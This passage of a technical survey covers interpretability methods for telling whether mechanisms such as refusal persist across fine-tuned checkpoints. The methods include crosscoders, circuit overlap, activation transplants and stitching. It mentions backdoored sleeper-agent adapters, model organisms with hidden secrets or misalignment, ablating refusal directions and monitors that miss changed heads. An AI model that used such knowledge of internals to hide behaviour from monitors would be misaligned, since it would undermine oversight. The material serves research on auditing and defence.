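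Minder and colleagues also ran a behavioural test, with consistent results. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. When they ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by Δ, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, a high Δ did not identify the more important features, but latent scaling did.

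The full BatchTopK dictionary missed much of the difference between the models. It closed 78% of the gap over those first tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the part it failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference as the part it captured. Refusal may therefore have changed even if a crosscoder shows no change in it. Minder and colleagues note that the method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, because both checkpoints share the same feature activation, fⱼ(x). If fine-tuning connected an existing refusal direction to a new kind of request, the crosscoder could show it as a new feature.

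### Dedicated features and Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK crosscoders still favour shared features because these help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counteract this by dividing the dictionary before training. Both models share one part, and each model also has its own part, in which the decoder vectors for the other model are fixed at zero.

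On artificial data with known features, this dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that trade-off because an auditor can check false positives but not the features the tool missed. In a persistence test, a false positive means reporting a change when both checkpoints share the feature. The researcher also sets the number of exclusive features in advance, for example at 5% of the dictionary, so their existence is not evidence that two checkpoints differ.

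Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers. One feature exclusive to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and steering against it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Anthropic reports that this feature appeared in all five runs of the method, and that a feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model appeared in four of five. These figures give a useful first indication of how often repeated runs find the same feature, but they cover only two selected features.

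The dictionary also had no close match for some directions that control behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a sycophancy vector for Llama from contrasting prompts and compared it with all 131,072 features. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38, far above the best match expected among random vectors but much too low to treat the vector and the feature as the same direction. So even if every feature persisted across checkpoints, this vector might not have.

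Narrow fine-tuning poses a different problem, because it changes so little that the reconstruction error barely registers it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two checkpoints:

‖(h_child − h_parent) − Σ fⱼ(x)(cⱼ − pⱼ)‖²

The sum runs only over the 80% of features set aside for differences. To make those differences larger, responses were generated from both checkpoints, and each response was run through both.

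Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. One had false beliefs about baking, one hid a secret word, one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, and several had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad advice. For each model, they took the three features whose decoder vectors were weighted most heavily towards the child model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most strongly. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models, while a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active features did so in four of the ten.

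Adding these features to the parent model often produced the child's behaviour. For example, the parent normally rejected a false claim about oven temperature but endorsed it when steered. The parent's later layers could already respond to the added vector, so a feature that seems exclusive to the child is not necessarily part of an entirely new mechanism.

Kassem and colleagues also ran a no-change control on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured the child's share of the combined vector length, which is 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long. All the features set aside for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect in steering. The method therefore doesn't produce false differences between identical models. But this control is easy to pass, because identical models have the same activations on every text, so there is no difference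 for the added loss term to capture. A harmless fine-tune of similar size would be a harder test.

Equal vector lengths also don't show that a feature kept its direction. In two more Delta-Crosscoder runs on fine-tuned models, most features had nearly equal lengths, but the cosines between their parent and child vectors clustered around 0.2. Narrow fine-tuning is unlikely to have turned most of a model's features that far, so the low cosines probably come from the crosscoder's training. Before calling a feature preserved, a researcher would need to compare its cosine with the cosines the same crosscoder gives for two copies of one checkpoint.

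## Same components: comparing circuits across checkpoints

A model's architecture determines which attention heads it has, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features depend on its random seed. Head 9 of layer 6 exists in both the parent and the child, and the child's version starts fine-tuning with the parent's weights. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the comparison, because a rotated copy of a model has the same heads performing the same functions. On this view, a mechanism persists if the heads and connections that carried out a behaviour before the update still do so afterwards.

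Head numbers can be compared only between related checkpoints. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so swapping two heads within a layer doesn't change the model's output, and training from a different random start can give any head any function. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small transformer from six random seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. All six models learned the task, but they used different heads.

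### Finding and comparing circuits

To find a circuit, the researcher scores every component and keeps those with the highest scores. With activation patching, a component's score is the average change in the model's answer over many pairs of contrasting prompts. Patching every connection takes too long in a large model, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes. EAP-IG refines this method by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two prompts in each pair.

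The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two top-10 lists share m heads, the index is m/(20 − m), so eight shared heads give 0.67 and nine give 0.82. The index also works for edges, the connections between components. A rank correlation compares the scores of all components and needs no cut-off, but the many unimportant components can dominate it.

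*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The prompts contradicted facts the models knew, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models followed the false statement 65–87% of the time and the tuned models only 22–37%, but both relied on largely the same heads.

| Model | Heads, top 10 | Edges, top 10 | Edges, top 50 | Edges, top 1,000 |
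|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. They concluded that tuning had reweighted an existing circuit instead of building a new one. For edges, the result depends on how many are compared. All three models have high overlap at 10 edges, but none of them does at 1,000.

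An ablation test supports the paper's conclusion about the heads. Ablating the five heads that most favoured the prompt's version of a fact made the base models follow that version 31 to 83 percentage points less often, and the tuned models 10 to 34 points less often. Ablating random sets of five heads from the upper half of the layers changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

### How much two unrelated lists share

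If two lists of k heads are drawn at random from a model's N heads, each head on the first list has a k/N chance of being on the second, so the lists share k²/N heads on average. In a model with 368 heads, two random top-5 lists share an average of 25/368, or 0.07, heads, and they share two or more about once in 700 comparisons. Pandere and colleagues rejected the null hypothesis of random draws for all of their head overlaps, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹.

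This null is too easy to reject, because some heads matter for almost every task. Xu ranked heads by how much their output varied with the content of the text. In models with about a billion parameters, general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above the task-specific heads. Suppose 20 of the 368 heads matter for nearly every task, and both top-5 lists are drawn at random from those 20. Two unrelated tasks would then share 25/20, or 1.25, heads on average, about 18 times the average under the null.

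A layer-matched control draws random lists with the same number of heads in each layer as the real lists. Xu's study of induction heads shows how much difference this makes. Induction heads continue repeated patterns by looking back to the B after "A B … A". Xu followed a GPT-2-style model with 144 heads as its training switched from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after the switch, an overlap of 1.00. Two random lists of five heads would match completely once in 481 million draws. But four of the five heads were in layer 8 and one was in layer 7, and each layer has 12 heads, so a layer-matched list would match once in 5,940 draws.

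That is still strong evidence against chance, but the update was mild. Both collections were English web text, the second phase was short, and the model was already well trained. Xu measured activations and attention across the switch. These measurements show that the heads kept their attention pattern, but not that the model still relied on them as much.

An other-task control compares the parent's refusal circuit with the child's circuits for unrelated tasks, found with the same method. The tasks must really be unrelated. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found largely the same few heads behind four biases that researchers usually study separately. If one of these biases served as the control for another, even a perfectly preserved circuit might not match the parent's much better than the control circuit does.

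Random heads can also look as informative as the real ones if researchers use the wrong measure. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), the top five heads for a task affected behaviour more than random sets did, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well. Heads that researchers choose because their outputs are easy to read may therefore not be the ones that produce the behaviour.

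Tied scores can also create overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two small theorem-proving models, one of them with three quarters of its weights held at zero. The models' top-10 lists of heads had an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered head, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

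### How much circuits vary within one checkpoint

Circuits also need a repeat level, which shows how much a circuit changes when the model stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. For the estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and repeated the search, the resulting circuits had an average edge overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks.

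Pandere and colleagues' edge overlaps of 0.39 to 0.61 could therefore be close to what two searches on a single checkpoint would give. This comparison is rough because the models, tasks and circuit sizes differ. But without knowing the overlap between repeated searches on the same Qwen checkpoint, we can't tell whether Qwen's 0.39 reflects a change in wiring or noise. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8.

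Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the method found circuits of nine and six edges for the indirect-object task, with only one edge in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the result can also depend on whether the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average or its value on another prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), different sentence templates activated distinct circuits. Both checkpoints therefore need the same method, settings and prompts.

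Lists of heads can be much more repeatable. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that lists of the top 100 heads from two halves of the data shared 96 to 99 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The lists shared a median of 84 heads when the dataset changed, and 55 when the type of question changed.

High repeatability does not show that a search has found the right components. When Sheng and Fu repeated their search on one checkpoint, the leading groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. A method can also find the wrong components every time. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* by planting a circuit in a known place. They trained sleeper agents with an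 adapter, a small set of added weights, and let the backdoor examples update only a designated part of it. The circuits their search found lay mostly inside that part, far more than chance would predict. In ordinary adapters, the circuits it found covered at least half of the adapter and were no more specific to the backdoor than random sets of the same size.

### Choosing heads afresh or keeping them fixed

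Gupta and colleagues studied what they call caving, when a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B". To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its output on the same question without the cue. In three instruction-tuned models, replacing the outputs of the best eight heads together reversed 69–92% of the changed answers. Replacing those of random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

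These heads seem to predate assistant training. In plain text, most base models abandoned correct answers when given a cue. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon. A comparison in chat format alone could therefore suggest that assistant training created the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 generic assistant examples without cues. Its caving rate in chat format rose to 86–94%, compared with 80% for a model with full supervised fine-tuning. The eight heads they had already found in Meta's instruction-tuned version accounted for 54–73% of the changed answers. Copying the base model's query and output weights for six such heads into the fully fine-tuned model left its caving rate at 81–82%, so those weights do not account for the difference between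 the two models. Swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between successive checkpoints from later training transferred most of the difference in how the checkpoints responded to cues.

Another analysis shows how much the choice of head matters. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a head's strongest attention fell on the letter of the cued option, and correlated this with the caving rate across checkpoints. The correlation was 0.96 when they chose the most cue-attentive head afresh at each of 15 checkpoints, but −0.47 across 10 checkpoints when they chose a head on the base model and kept it.

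The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different numbers of checkpoints. The −0.47 comes from only ten checkpoints, so it is also compatible with no relation (the 95% interval is about −0.85 to 0.23 if the checkpoints are treated as independent). The 0.96 mostly reflects the gap between base and post-trained models. Among the ten post-trained checkpoints, the correlation for freshly chosen heads was 0.58.

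Attention to the cued letter also partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. Even without a cue, the heads in two of the model families attended to that letter on 22–47% of the questions where the model chose it, and on 4% of those it answered correctly. The 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that one head drives caving at every checkpoint.

Choosing the top-scoring head separately in each checkpoint always produces a result, even if the head is different each time, so researchers should report which head they chose. Keeping the parent's head fixed misses any other head that now performs the same function. It can also exaggerate a decline, because the parent's head ranked first partly by luck and will tend to score lower on new prompts even if nothing has changed. Researchers can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the head on half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half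 in both checkpoints.

The same test should then be run in reverse, with heads chosen on the child and scored on the parent. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) repeatedly screened every head throughout the pretraining of three models. The first induction circuit to form and the final one overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.33. In one model, the circuit only gained heads, but in the other two, some early heads dropped out, and tracking only the final heads backwards would have missed them.

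### Same heads, different heads and new roles

A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm has changed. Tigges and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found, in Sheng and Fu's summary, that algorithms and types of component can persist while the individual heads change. Testing for this means comparing what the old and new heads do. In one of Xu's code-word models, for example, the four circuit heads attended to the word's first mention 42 to 95 times as much as to an average position. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating four other heads in the same layer had no effect. If a child's new heads passed the same two tests, the explanation of the behaviour would still hold, but a monitor attached to the old heads might fail.

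Conversely, the same heads can take on a new function. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Before fine-tuning, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if a researcher ablates the name movers. After three epochs, one backup head had become a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the right name's score had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. This head was in the circuit both before and after fine-tuning, so an overlap measure would count it as preserved.

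Backup heads can also make an ablation test misleading. If they compensate more strongly in the child, ablating the name movers does less damage, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the name movers no longer matter.

Chhabra and colleagues also damaged the circuit by fine-tuning the model on sentences that ended with a random name. The name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the model developed no new mechanism to suppress that name. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms after a few passes. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the damage.

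Scoring each head's role shows such changes. Pandere and colleagues used a scale from −1, for heads that favour the remembered fact, to +1, for those that favour the prompt. Between the base and tuned models, two or three heads in each family changed which of the two they favoured.

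## Same causal role: moving a mechanism from one checkpoint to another

Scoring a head's role in each model separately doesn't show whether the two versions are interchangeable. On the causal view, the researcher tests this by transplanting activations or a direction from the parent into the child and checking whether the child behaves as it does with its own.

The argument for this view is that networks can use similar activations differently. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained small networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. All of them got more than 99.99% of trials right. The recurrent networks kept a running count in their hidden state, whereas the transformers recomputed the count at every step. CKA and a related measure still gave the two kinds of hidden state higher similarity scores than this difference would suggest. When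 Grant exchanged hidden states between the two kinds of network, accuracy was low because the transformers did not rely on a stored count.

### Cross-model activation patching

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) used transplants to explain why training on arithmetic had improved a model's performance on an unrelated task, keeping track of objects in seven boxes. The model read statements such as "The apple is in Box F" and had to complete "Box F contains the". Meta's Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%, while Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, reached 67%.

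Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that kept Llama's accuracy at its full 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average. The same heads alone gave 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, while random sets of the same size gave at most 1%. Some of the 72 heads detect where in the text the right object is, others transmit this position to the end of the prompt, and "value fetcher" heads use it to look up the object. To confirm that the heads carry positions, they took the position heads' outputs from a prompt about the third box and inserted them into a run on another prompt. The model then tended to name the third object in that other prompt. The groups of heads had the same roles in all four models.

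Cross-model activation patching runs two models on the same prompt, whereas ordinary activation patching runs one model on two prompts. Prakash and colleagues ran Goat on a prompt and saved the outputs of one group of heads. They then ran Llama on the same prompt, replaced the outputs of the same heads with Goat's, and let Llama's later layers finish the computation. Goat's value fetcher outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and its position transmitter outputs also raised accuracy substantially. Patching from FLoat gave similar results. None of these patches needed a fitted map between the models, so the fine-tuned models' outputs were still in a form that Llama could use.

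The result for the value fetchers is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Their outputs contain the name of the object, so the transplant gave Llama the answer that Goat had found. This would work whatever method Goat had used, as long as Llama's last layers could read the answer. The position transmitters are a better test, because Llama's own value fetchers had to use the positions from Goat. The study covers only one task, and all the transplants went from a fine-tuned model into the original.

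### The recovery ratio

To test persistence, the researcher can remove the child's version of a mechanism, insert the parent's, and measure how much of the lost behaviour returns:

recovery = (transplanted − removed) / (original − removed)

Suppose the child refuses 90% of harmful prompts, and ablating its refusal direction reduces this to 10%. The researcher then runs the parent on the same prompts and adds the parent's component along its own refusal direction to the child's ablated activations. If the child now refuses 74%, the recovery is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.80. Recovery is 0 if the transplant leaves the refusal rate at 10% and 1 if it restores the original 90%. It can exceed 1 if the parent's mechanism is stronger, and it is negative if the transplant lowers the rate below 10%.

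The researcher also has to measure refusals of harmless prompts. A vector that makes the child refuse everything would have a high recovery ratio on harmful prompts, even though it wouldn't distinguish them from harmless ones as the original mechanism does.

The ratio is unreliable when ablation has little effect. If ablation only reduces refusals from 90% to 85%, an error of two percentage points in the transplanted rate changes the recovery by 0.4. Ratios can also exaggerate small changes in probability. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model choosing between two names. An intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. This halves the difference between the names' logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities), but the model still chooses the right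 name.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, defend measures based on logits. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself. For example, three components that each account for half the logit difference would together change the answer. Reporting both the behaviour and the logits, along with the three quantities in the ratio, avoids having to choose between the two measures.

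### Steering each checkpoint with the other's direction

A direction is easier to move between checkpoints than a group of heads, and researchers can test moving it from either checkpoint to the other. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* for backtracking, when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with its reasoning-fine-tuned version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

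The reasoning model wrote 300 solutions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o marked where they backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran these texts through both models and took the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. For each model, they subtracted the average over all the texts to get one vector. They then steered each model with each vector and counted words such as "wait" and "hmm".

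| Source of the vector | Effect in the base model | Effect in the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | More backtracking |
| Reasoning model | No backtracking | More backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74 and similar effects in the reasoning model. The effect depended on which model received the vector. If fine-tuning had changed the vector and left the later layers alone, the effect would have depended on which model the vector came from. The base model therefore already had the direction, but only the reasoning model's later layers turned it into backtracking. Much of the mechanism existed before fine-tuning if it is identified by its direction, but the direction's causal role was new.

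The base model's vector produced backtracking in the reasoning model. A researcher who tested it only there might have concluded that a backtracking mechanism had persisted, although the base model never had one. A transfer test of persistence therefore needs to show that the parent's vector also produces the behaviour in the parent.

The direction explains only part of backtracking. It was active in many places where the reasoning model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The direction also didn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that contributes to backtracking. The study covers only one pair of models.

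### Learning which parts can be exchanged

If two checkpoints represent the same mechanism in different coordinates, a direct transplant may fail. Grant's method, Model Alignment Search, learns a map for each model so that part of one model's activation can replace the corresponding part of the other's. It extends distributed alignment search, which finds exchangeable subspaces within one model.

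Each model gets a rotation, Q_parent or Q_child, with an overall scale. The rotation should move the information that matters for behaviour into the first k coordinates. A matrix D keeps these coordinates and sets the others to zero. A transplant from parent to child then gives

h′ = Q_child⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_child h_child + D Q_parent h_parent]

Suppose k is 1, the child's rotated activation is (2, 5, 1), and the parent's is (7, 3, 4). The swap produces (7, 5, 1), which the method rotates back into the child's coordinates. The child then finishes its computation from this activation. In the counting task, it should produce the number of responses that fits the parent's count.

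Training adjusts the rotations so that such swaps succeed in both directions between parent and child. It also includes swaps between two inputs within each model, which make the rotations less likely to use activity that has no effect on that model's output. Grant tests the method on new inputs and reports the accuracy in the worst direction, so a high score means that swaps work both ways.

Grant could exchange the behaviour of two recurrent networks trained on the same counting task using just four dimensions. Grant also trained networks to round the count to a multiple of three or give its remainder after division by four. Within each of these networks, Grant could exchange a number between two inputs, but exchanges between these networks and the ones trained on ordinary counting worked less well. The networks seem to encode numbers differently depending on the task.

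In a test closer to safety, Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but it did not work significantly better between two non-toxic models than between mixed pairs. A poor exchange with a known safe model is therefore not by itself a sign of toxicity. The score measured how well one model reproduced another's tokens, so it may partly reflect how predictable each model's text was.

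### Stitching together dissimilar networks

Model stitching is an older and less restrictive method. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, usually a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network performs well, researchers conclude that the two representations are compatible.

*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu, 2022) reported unexpected behaviour in this test, including high accuracy when layers from very different depths were joined. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) reported successfully stitching networks for entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. Stitching succeeded even when clustered random noise replaced a network's activations.

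Geometry helps explain these successes. A linear map plus a constant can send ten points to any ten targets if the points span nine dimensions. If the first network's activations form ten tight clusters, the stitching layer can move each cluster to a place where the second network gives the right label, even if the clusters don't represent anything the second network normally uses.

A test of refusal is even easier to pass, because it needs only two clusters. If the parent's activations separate harmful from harmless prompts in any way, a trained map can send the activations for harmful prompts to a region where the child refuses. Passing the test would therefore show little more than a working probe does. In Grant's counting networks, stitching was nearly perfect even with a map of rank 2. Stitching replaces the whole activation, so the map needs to produce only one activation that works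 for each answer. Model Alignment Search swaps only part of the activation, and that part has to work with the rest of the receiving model's activation.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether stitching rates a layer as most similar to itself in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They compared layers within each of 20 image classifiers, ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers. When they trained the stitching layer on the classification task, stitching matched a layer to itself 64% of the time in the convolutional networks and 24% in the transformers. When they instead fitted the stitching layer to match the receiving layer's activations, it did so every time. Training on the task had started from this fitted map, so the training caused the errors. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the errors to activations unlike any the receiving network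 normally produces.

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found that matching activations does not prevent every false positive. One network had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel that indicated the class, and another had learned from ordinary images. Their deep layers scored as highly similar under every standard form of stitching. The researchers then generated inputs that produced almost the same activations as real images in the first network but could produce quite different activations in the second. They fitted the stitching layer on these inputs, using the second network's responses as the target. Agreement on real images fell to chance, because the networks relied on different features.

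These experiments used image classifiers, but the geometric argument applies to language models too. For a parent and child, the safest first test is to transplant the mechanism without a map, which their shared coordinates often allow. If that fails, the researcher can fit a map on ordinary text, as in the earlier subspace comparisons. Model Alignment Search instead trains the map on behaviour, so it needs the same controls as stitching, even though it restricts the map more.

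### Activations the model never produces

A transplant can also change behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding mean differences, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces.

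They also constructed a small network in which adding a difference-in-means vector gives a misleading result. One of its hidden units activates only if h₁ + h₂ is greater than h₃ + h₄. The two sums are always equal for class A, and the second is larger for class B, so the unit is inactive on all natural inputs. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sums are now 1 and 0.5, so the unit activates and changes the answer to class A. A researcher would see the expected change in behaviour, although the network never uses this unit to recognise class A in natural inputs.

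An unnatural activation doesn't change the output if it differs from natural ones only in dimensions that don't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in many contexts, because a side effect may appear only in some of them. They also added a penalty for unnatural activations when training the map. With a small penalty, the activations moved closer to the natural distribution and the swaps remained as accurate as without it.

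Adding a large vector can have an effect through its size alone, because each layer rescales its input and the addition therefore weakens everything else in the residual stream. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 20. The sum has length 22.4, so after rescaling, the original content has 45% of its former strength. A vector of the same length in almost any other direction would do the same, and this could weaken a refusal or make a model hesitate, whatever concept the vector represents.

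In Ward and colleagues' backtracking experiment, random noise made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, while its text remained coherent. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than the noise, and it also outperformed vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

### The dispute over dormant subspaces

Makelov and colleagues argue that a search for an exchangeable subspace can find a mechanism that the model doesn't use. They illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

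0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries x to the output. Now patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the activation for another input, x′. The hidden units become ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is

2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

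The patch works perfectly, although it leaves the third unit unchanged. It transfers the information about x′ from the first unit to the second unit, which is normally silent.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. On the task with John and Mary, they looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, both in the residual stream and in the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions but writes to a residual stream of 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect the MLP's output. They patched along each direction, then repeated both patches without the part of the direction that does not affect the components that read it.

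| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on dimensions that cannot affect the output by themselves. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect without its component in such dimensions. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for such searches because everything the earlier layers contribute at that token must pass through it.

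Wu and colleagues object to calling the MLP result an illusion. They applied the same test to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries x. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output weights map to zero leaves only 20% of its effect, so the test rejects the right answer too. They also consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find any mechanism. In their own experiments, searching the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and searching the MLP changed 4%, so the two groups largely agree on where the information is.

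Makelov and colleagues' strongest reply is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A search that succeeds with random weights is poor evidence of what the model learned in training. For persistence, whether the child normally uses the pathway matters more than whether the result is called an "illusion". If a transplant works only through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts, the mechanism has not persisted. The whole-component patch is a useful check because it inserts only activations that the component produces naturally. Removing the ignored part is also informative, but a reduced effect doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

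### Why a shared mechanism may fail to transfer

Backup heads like those in GPT-2 can make a transplant hard to assess. Suppose the child refuses 90% of harmful prompts, and still refuses 80% after the mechanism is ablated because backup heads compensate. The transplant can then restore only ten percentage points, a difference that sampling error can easily hide. Ablating the backup heads as well, in both the removed and the transplanted conditions, would make the test more sensitive.

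A vector can also be applied at the wrong strength. Ward and colleagues' vector caused backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. If fine-tuning has doubled the distance between harmful and harmless activations, a vector with the parent's usual length may be too weak for the child. The researcher should therefore test a range of strengths, including one that matches this distance in the child. Reporting the results at every strength also shows whether the behaviour appears only when the vector is large enough to damage the text.

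The transplant also has to be made at the right token positions. Ward and colleagues got the strongest effect from activations at the start of the sentence before a backtrack, and a weaker one from the backtrack itself. Grant's transformers count the tokens again at every step, so replacing the activation at a single position leaves the earlier tokens available for the next count. For such models, Grant offers a version of the method that exchanges activations at every position up to a chosen point.

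A transplant can also fail because later layers have changed. If they still use the same information but in different coordinates, a fitted map should restore the effect, as it did for Duan's privacy probe. If they have stopped using the information, the child's own vector will fail too, as in Ward and colleagues' base model, where neither vector caused backtracking. On the causal view, such a child has lost the mechanism, even if its activations still contain the direction.

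### Controls for a transplant

The first control is a self-transplant. Putting the child's saved activations back into the same run should change nothing, so any change suggests a software error. A more informative version is to measure the child's direction again on new prompts, insert it, and calculate the recovery. This gives a baseline for the transplant between checkpoints, since even an unchanged mechanism may not produce full recovery when the measurement is noisy or captures only part of it.

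Random vectors show how much effect any disturbance of the same size has. Vectors for other concepts are a stricter control, as they were for cosines. Both kinds of control vector should have the same length as the real vector or, better, disturb the model's ordinary output by the same amount, as in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy experiment.

Another control uses a donor that lacks the behaviour. In the box-tracking experiment, Vicuna would be a suitable donor because it was hardly more accurate than Llama, so its value fetcher outputs should not raise Llama's accuracy to 82%. A successful transplant from such a donor would not necessarily be an error. Llama's base model did not backtrack, but its vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model. Success would show that the inserted vector does not account for the difference between the donor and the receiving model, and that the receiving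 model supplies the rest of the mechanism.

With invented figures, the refusal example might give these results:

| Inserted after ablation | Harmful prompts refused | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 |
| Random vector of equal length | 14% | 0.05 |
| Wrong-concept vector of equal length | 22% | 0.15 |
| Vector from a donor that never refuses | 26% | 0.20 |
| Parent's refusal vector | 74% | 0.80 |
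| Child's own vector, measured again | 82% | 0.90 |

The parent's vector does far better than the controls, so size and general disturbance don't explain its effect. Its recovery should be compared with 0.90, the recovery from the child's own vector, because the method doesn't reach 1 even within a single checkpoint. Whether the 0.10 gap between the two vectors matters depends on how much recovery varies between sets of prompts and on the margin the researcher chose in advance. Running the same test with the child's vector in the parent would show whether the exchange works in both directions.

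## Does a failing probe mean that the mechanism has changed?

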